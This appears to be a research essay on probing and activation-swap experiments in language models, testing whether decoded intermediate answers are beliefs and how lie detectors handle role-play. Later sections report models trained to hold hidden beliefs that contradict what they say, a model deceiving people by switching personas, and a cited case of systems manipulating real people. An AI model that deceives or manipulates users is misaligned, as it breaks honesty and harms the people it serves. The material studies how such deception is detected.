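Mehrafarin and Konstas used swaps to test which activations in a chain of thought could lead to the right answer without the rest of the chain. They ran 9,120 questions from 25 tasks with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and a direct prompt asking for only the answer. They then swapped the activation at each token of the chain into the last token of the direct prompt, at layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B or layer 25 of Qwen 2.5 7B. A swap succeeded if the model then answered the direct prompt correctly.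 Averaged over the tasks, 17% of swaps succeeded for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

These percentages don't measure the share of activations that contain the answer. Without any swap, Llama answered 46% of questions correctly from the direct prompt and Qwen answered 52%, so a typical swap lowered accuracy. Guessing also affects these percentages. A model that picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, and 46% of Qwen's activations succeeded on six tasks with two possible answers, compared with 22% on the others.

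School arithmetic problems give a clearer positive result. Llama answered 9% correctly from the direct prompt, while 26% of the swaps succeeded, which is hard to explain by guessing. However, the model could write up to 400 tokens after a swap, so a swap could succeed by getting the model to calculate again, even if the activation did not contain the result.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question by averaging its successful activations and subtracting half the average of the failed ones. They turned the last activation of the direct prompt to point along this direction, keeping its length unchanged. This raised accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% for a full chain of thought. On arithmetic problems, the model wrote short calculations, such as "$21 + $50 = $71", before its answer.

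The experiment shows that one changed activation can lead the model to the right answer, but not that the model had already found it. The researchers needed the answer key to sort the activations into successes and failures, so the direction itself can contain information about the correct answer. Suppose the correct option is B. An activation from just before the model writes "B" tends to produce B in the direct run, so it counts as a success even if the chain then rejects B. The average of such activations points towards writing B. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46% and 50%, about the same as without any intervention. A program trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt didn't help either.

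It also shows that the results depend heavily on where researchers intervene. Turning the activation fully towards the average of the successful ones once, before the first token, gave 80% accuracy for Llama and 82% for Qwen. Doing the same at every generated token gave 6% for both.

### Checking the intervention first

Han and colleagues found that, in Qwen3.5-4B on the DecisionDepth puzzles, the next mention was far easier to decode than the final answer. They then tested whether this information affected what the model did. They pushed activations at layer 20 by 40% of their length in the direction that most shifted the probe's output toward a different option.

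Before interpreting any results, Han and colleagues tried the method where it should most obviously work, at the point where the model writes its answer. It changed none of 400 answers. The intervention did affect the model, since it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases just before mentions of wrong options. Under a rule they had set in advance, they declared the experiment uninterpretable. Without that check, they could have reported that the final answer never changed and concluded that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

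They then ran an exploratory swap, also at layer 20. They replaced the activation just before the model named one option, B, with the activation from just before it named another option, C, in the same chain.

| Inserted activation | Next mention becomes C | Next mention stays B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| From before a mention of C | 0.700 | 0.277 |
| From a random position in the chain | 0.086 | 0.524 |
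| From before another mention of B | 0.006 | 0.982 |
| Original plus noise of matched size | 0.003 | 0.990 |

The controls show that the effect depends on which option the inserted activation belongs to. Noise is a poor control on its own because inserting it had no effect, whereas inserting a real activation from the wrong place stopped the model from naming B almost half the time.

The final answer changed in 2 of 397 chains with the swap (0.005) and 1 of 397 without it (0.003). A 95% interval for 2 of 397 reaches only about 1.8%, so sampling error isn't the main concern. But the puzzle was still in the prompt, so the model could name the wrong option and then still work out the right answer. Han and colleagues also didn't specify beforehand how small an effect had to be to count as no effect, and they don't claim that the final answer is independent of the swap.

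They are equally careful about the 0.700 result. Replacing the activation just before a name should change that name, because the model is about to write it. The result confirms that the activation controls the next mention, but a decision between the options would have to affect more than the next few words.

### A test for intermediate answers

To test whether a model uses the intermediate answer that a forced-answer probe seems to read, we would change that answer partway through a chain and measure the forced answer at that point, the reasoning the model writes if it continues, and the final answer. None of the experiments above measured all three.

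Several chains for the same question could supply the material. Suppose two chains both end at B, but after the third sentence one has the forced answer A and the other has C. Neither is the final answer, so a change from C to A can't come from simply moving the model closer to its usual conclusion. A narrow swap would replace only the part of the activation that the probe reads:

h′ = h + P(d − h)

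Here h is the original activation, d is the activation from the other chain, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen directions. Swapping only this part leaves most of the other information in place. Because probe weights can miss the directions that matter, it would make sense to repeat the test using the directions in which the average activations differ, and again swapping the whole activation. Every token in the last sentence may also need to be changed, since the model can otherwise use attention to recover the old answer from a neighbouring token.

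| Forced answer | Later reasoning | Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The model uses the intermediate answer as it reasons |
| Changes | Same | Same | The information matters mainly when the model is interrupted |
| Same | Changes | Changes | The swap changed something else that the reasoning depends on |
| Changes | Same | Changes | The information bypasses the text, or the swap biases the answer tokens |
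| Same | Same | Same | The model doesn't use the information, or the swap missed it |

A letter preference like the one in Sosis's experiment would probably produce the second pattern. If the model tends to say C when interrupted, a swap could remove that tendency and change the forced answer without affecting the calculation.

A real intermediate answer could give the same pattern if the model later revises it. A model whose intermediate answer is C might check its work and end at B, and it might still end at B if we changed C to A, because the check would overturn either answer. An unchanged final answer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the intermediate answer on the questions where revision is most interesting. The sentences straight after the swap are more informative. If the model starts to argue for A, or rejects A where it would have rejected C, the swap has affected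 its reasoning. Forcing an answer after each of the next few sentences would show how long the effect lasts.

The swap should first pass a test where it has to work, such as just before the model names its answer. Swapping between two chains with the same forced answer would show how much disturbance any swap causes. If the model samples its tokens, the final answer will sometimes change without a swap, so each chain needs several continuations with the swap and several without it. Han and colleagues also recommend setting the smallest effect of interest before the run and reporting the changes in the next mention and the final answer as a paired interval.

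Researchers should then apply the same procedure to the information the final-answer probe reads, at the same tokens and with swaps of similar size. If the forced-answer probe has the lower loss but only swapping the final-answer probe's information changes the later reasoning, then the model's later reasoning depends less on the target that is easier to predict.

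## Deciding whether a decoded answer is a belief

Even if a swap changes the later reasoning, the model may have been using a plan to write a certain letter rather than a view about which option is correct. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They chose these so that a representation that meets them would function as a belief in the model and help people understand the model. Each requirement comes in degrees, and the better a representation meets all four, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

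### The four requirements

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions whose answers we would expect the model to have learned. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. If the decoded answers were mostly false and the model performed just as well, calling them beliefs would not help explain its performance. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. Testing should start with simple questions, just as we would start interpreting a speaker of an unknown language with talk about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy.

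Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1, and a rephrased sentence should get the same probability as the original. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A measurement that changes with the wording is unreliable, and if the decoded beliefs conflict, we can't tell what the model believes. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence for the idea of belief to be useful. We can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

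Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. If "true" lay in one direction for statements about cities and in the opposite direction for statements about plants, the model would have two representations of truth. The requirement is mainly practical, because we want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers we don't know. We can't train a truth probe on those questions, so we need one trained on other questions to work on them too. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between having a single truth direction for every sentence and having no consistent direction even within a narrow subject.

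The use requirement is that the model tends to rely on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. In one hypothetical example, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, its advice has got worse in the way we would expect from a false belief about umbrellas. The more systematically such interventions have the expected effect, the better the representation meets the requirement.

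### What a low loss contributes

A low test loss is, at most, evidence of the probe's accuracy. The test questions usually share the format and subject of the training questions, so the loss doesn't show whether a decoded answer would stay the same if the question were reworded, or whether the probe would work on other formats and subjects. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the answer.

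Even as a measure of accuracy, test loss is useful only if the labels are answers the model should get right. A low loss means that the decoded answers are mostly true if the labels come from an answer key for basic facts, but if the labels are forced answers, it means only that the decoded answers match what the model writes when interrupted. The smallest model in Sosis's experiment did no better than chance when it answered immediately, so a probe that predicted those answers with a loss of zero would also be right only about a third of the time.

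A probe's probability can differ from the model's confidence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a forecaster who relies entirely on stock tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of each tip. These forecasts depend completely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Training likewise rewards a probe for its own predictions. If a model is certain of its answer to every question but the probe can identify that answer only 70% of the time, a well-calibrated probe will give its preferred option a probability of 0.7.

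Researchers draw on Harding (2023), who requires that a representation carry information, that the model use that information, and that the representation be able to misrepresent. They define a forced answer as whatever the model answers when interrupted, so it can't be wrong about that, whereas a belief that B is correct can be wrong. To treat the forced answer as a belief, they must also claim that the activation represents the answer to the question, and then check that claim against the answer key.

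### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and the probes did well even on a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b and then tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Test statements | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81.0% to 82.6% | 72.2% to 76.6% |
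| Negated statements | 37.3% to 40.8% | 43.1% to 55.5% |
| Negated statements, after extra training | 52.6% to 60.1% | 56.7% to 62.9% |

The ranges cover three layers. The extra training used the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject. About half the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored roughly 18% on the negated facts, because it would have been wrong on the negation of each statement it had classified correctly. So these probes did respond to negation, but far too little. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some property that accompanies truth in the training data. Many properties would fit, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and containing no negation.

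They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that replaces labels with a form of coherence. Its probe receives a statement and its negation, gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe for giving both sentences 0.5. At one layer the loss was only 0.003, so the outputs were almost perfectly coherent in this narrow sense, but they carried hardly any information about truth. Accuracy was 56.8%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.990 and sentences with one 0.012.

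The negation failure has now mostly been solved. *Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addresses it with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that simple supervised probes can find a truth direction when a model has a distinct one. If that's right, a probe's failure to transfer is often evidence about the model and not just a sign of a weak probe.

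It is less clear that a single truth direction works for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against this from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found different directions for positive and negated statements about cities. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a newer proposal by Ying and colleagues, the Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis, in which some truth directions work across many subjects and others only in one. If this is right, models would partly meet the uniformity requirement.

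### Three things an answer probe may read

An answer probe may be decoding the model's tendency to write a particular word, its prediction of its own output, or its judgement that something is true. On ordinary questions, these often correspond to the same answer, so a low test loss doesn't show which one the probe decodes.

When a model plays a character who is wrong, the option it mentions next can differ from its final answer, and both can differ from the answer it would give out of character. Suppose a model playing an astronomer who follows Ptolemy has to say which body the planets travel around: (A) the Sun, (B) the Earth or (C) the Moon. It is about to write that C can't be right because the Moon itself moves, so the next option it mentions will be C. Its final answer will be B, and it would probably also choose B if forced to answer immediately. Out of character, it would answer A.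 A probe that outputs C is decoding the option the model is about to mention, one that outputs B is predicting the model's answer, and one that outputs A may be decoding a judgement about astronomy.

Han and colleagues separate readiness from prediction by fitting a second probe to the next mention. They add that even a strong readout of the final answer doesn't show when the model committed to it. For example, Boppana and colleagues found that when a probe on GPT-OSS disagreed with the model's forced answer on MMLU questions, the probe was right more often. The probe could have done this by predicting where the reasoning would end, even if the model favoured another option at the time.

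To separate predictions from judgements of truth, we need models that knowingly say false things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models. In half of the replies, the model played one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper defined a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and kept only questions on which this belief was correct. It then tested whether existing probes ranked replies that agree with the default belief above replies that contradict it.

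Most of the probes did well at first, but they could have succeeded just by detecting the prompt, because every false reply followed a role-play prompt and every true one followed a neutral prompt. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the role-play prompt. They also built three more tests. The true answer was less probable than the false one in the first test, contradicted a character's private belief in the second, and broke a formatting instruction in the third. In the formatting test, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

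The table gives ranking scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near zero means that the probe nearly always prefers the false answer.

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | True answer less probable | True answer against character's belief | True answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
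| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the first row was trained on negated statements, which fixed the negation problem, but it still confused truth with following instructions. The last row is the researchers' own probe. They designed its training data to break these associations, so its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising. Its score with the role-play prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. But other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests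 but only 0.171 with the shared role-play prompt.

The task is also easier for these probes than for an answer probe, because they read the token that ends a reply, when the activations can already reflect the whole statement. Their success suggests that the model still distinguishes true statements from false ones while in character. It doesn't show that the correct answer was present in the activations while the model was composing a false answer.

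Even if a probe reads a judgement, that judgement may belong to a character in the text rather than to the model. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Some versions say that Noor sees the swap and others that she doesn't. They trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) to predict whether a statement about the milk was true, and whether Noor would think it true. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than the baseline at predicting what Noor would think, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

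Noor's view, like disc colour in Othello, depends on a combination of facts, in her case what is in the pitcher and whether she saw the swap. Since the probes were linear, the model had probably combined these facts itself. The information also seems to affect the output. Pushing activations in the direction of "true for Noor but false in fact" raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 0.33 to 0.66, while a random direction left it at 0.33. A single model can therefore represent what is true and what a character thinks at the same time, and the labels used to train a probe determine which of them it finds.

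Some researchers doubt that a single believer exists behind the characters. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Marks and colleagues (2026) argue that a model always picks the persona that best fits the context. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites a worrying consequence from the same work: a model could deceive people by switching to an ignorant persona, even though "no persona is ever lying". Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by using the default belief, which takes the assistant as the standard. They chose it for safety, because a false answer can harm users whether or not the model is in character. This is sensible for a lie detector, but it doesn't settle what a model believes while playing a role.

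Another way to test probes is to train a model to have a known hidden belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs contradicted what they said, and verified those beliefs in the models' chains of thought. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that were readable there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

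### Applying the requirements to forced answers

At first, the only evidence from a probe trained on forced answers is its test loss. The table lists the further evidence each requirement needs and whether a mere preference for the letter C would meet that requirement.

| Requirement | Test | Data | If the probe reads only a letter preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare decoded options with the answer key | Questions the model can answer at once, and positions just after it has worked out the answer | It scores about chance |
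| Coherence | Check that the decoded content stays the same when the wording changes | Reordered options, paraphrases and negated questions | It stays at C while the content beside C changes |
| Uniformity | Use the same probe on other subjects without retraining | Forced answers on several subjects, early and late in the chain | It may pass, because the preference can carry over too |
| Use | Change the decoded answer and follow the later reasoning | Pairs of chains with different forced answers at the same point | Only the forced answer changes |

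The accuracy test has to leave out the most interesting cases, which are hunches that the model later corrects. These are usually false, so a probe that read them perfectly would look inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest establishing a method on true beliefs first, then extending it to false ones. Here that means testing the probe where the model should already know the answer, and only then interpreting what it decodes earlier in the chain.

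To test coherence, we can keep the partial chain and rotate the options in the question, so that 120 appears beside B, then C, then A. If the model favours 120, the decoded letter should move with it. Checking that the probabilities of A, B and C add up to 1 isn't enough, because the softmax guarantees that. It helps to test the forced answers first, which doesn't require a probe. If they don't follow the content, a probe that predicts them well can't be coherent either.

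Negation is harder to test because "Which of these is not the result?" has two correct answers when there are three options. It's easier to turn each option into a pair of statements, such as "The result is 120" and "The result is not 120", and require a yes-or-no answer to each. If the three positive statements get probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, they add up to 1.7, so they can't all be coherent degrees of belief in mutually exclusive options. A probe trained on letters can't decode these yes-or-no answers, so researchers would have to train one on statements from the beginning.

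To show uniformity, the probe should beat the per-position baseline on the new subject, because otherwise a shared letter preference could be mistaken for transfer. Moving from sums to everyday knowledge would be a harder test than moving between two similar exams, such as MMLU and GPQA. The swaps described in the previous section would be evidence of use if the later reasoning changes to fit the new answer.

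None of the four requirements covers how beliefs change over time, although the experiment was about beliefs that a model revises. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this open, suggesting only that some beliefs should perhaps stay stable as new information arrives within a conversation. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues study whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. They warn that datasets with correct answers make it hard to separate consistency from the ability to solve the task.

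The probability axioms give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent believer would be certain that the answer is 120 as soon as it read the question, and would not need a chain of thought. Any standard for what a model believes partway through its chain of thought therefore has to allow for unfinished calculations. One reasonable requirement is that the decoded answer shifts when the text supplies a relevant step, such as 6,000 / 50 = 120, and stays the same after an irrelevant sentence.

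### Whether language models have beliefs at all

On many accounts, belief doesn't require any particular internal representation. Decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true thinks P is more likely. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and David Lewis attribute beliefs by finding the interpretation that makes the best sense of what a person says and does. On this view, failing to find a single truth direction wouldn't show that a model has no beliefs, and a probe would only be a convenient way to predict the model's behaviour.

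Herrmann and Levinstein accept that behavioural accounts of belief work for people, but think that language models need a different approach. A model can't receive a payment for an accurate forecast, and its behaviour is mostly text, whereas researchers can inspect and edit every activation. This contrast was fair in 2024, but it is weaker now that models also act in the world. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a case of systems manipulating real people to advance their aims. I think the behavioural view deserves more weight than probing studies usually give it, but one forced answer is very little behaviour to judge by. A belief that B is correct should also show up when we phrase the interruption differently, ask for a numerical answer, or let the model act on its answer in a later step. A preference for the letter C would fail most of these tests.

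Others doubt that a text predictor could have beliefs at all. Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argues that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which. We may say it contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about making money still needs beliefs about companies to do so. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth in many areas. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. The reply seems right to me, but it shows only that training to predict words doesn't rule out beliefs, not that any model has them. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge this, and point out that in some settings selection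 doesn't favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that a model may represent the world, but argue that a representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If you aren't a head chef, you can imagine that you are without making a mistake, but a belief that you are is defective because it is false. Training on raw text gives a model's internal states the function of predicting text, and a false representation can serve that function perfectly well. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think that models trained only on raw text generally have no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the same states a new standard of correctness, though human raters can reward only what they think is true.

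They make the same distinction for coherence. We ought to have consistent beliefs because we are trying to represent a world without contradictions. A model trained only on text aims to match writing that is full of contradictions, so inconsistency is not a failing in it. Norms of coherence apply to a model that aims at truth, as they do to us, whether or not it meets them. The Qwen chat models in Sosis's experiment may aim at truth, depending on how far their training rewarded it. Contradictory answers from them would still be hard to interpret, because they could be failures of rationality or faithful copies of contradictory training text.

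To apply these norms to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a statement p from its answers to "Is it the case that p?":

credence(p) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If a model asked whether p is true puts probability 0.30 on "yes" and similar replies, 0.10 on "no" and similar replies, and the rest on evasions, its credence in p is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. This definition doesn't require its credence in "not p" to be 0.25. Suppose that credence is 0.60. We can measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The total is 0.423 if p is true and 0.723 if p is false. Lowering both credences by 0.175, to 0.575 and 0.425, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the totals to 0.361 and 0.661. The coherent credences are more accurate whether p is true or false, which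 is the standard argument that anyone who aims at truth should have coherent credences.

This credence is very close to a soft forced answer, with "yes" and "no" in place of letters. Hofweber and colleagues call what it measures revealed belief, and they say this measure won't work for models that can lie. It would attribute belief in Ptolemy's astronomy to a model that was only role-playing someone who believed it. Detecting a lie requires a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the model's answers, and they are unsure whether one is possible. A forced-answer probe doesn't provide one, because its labels come from the answers the model gives when interrupted.
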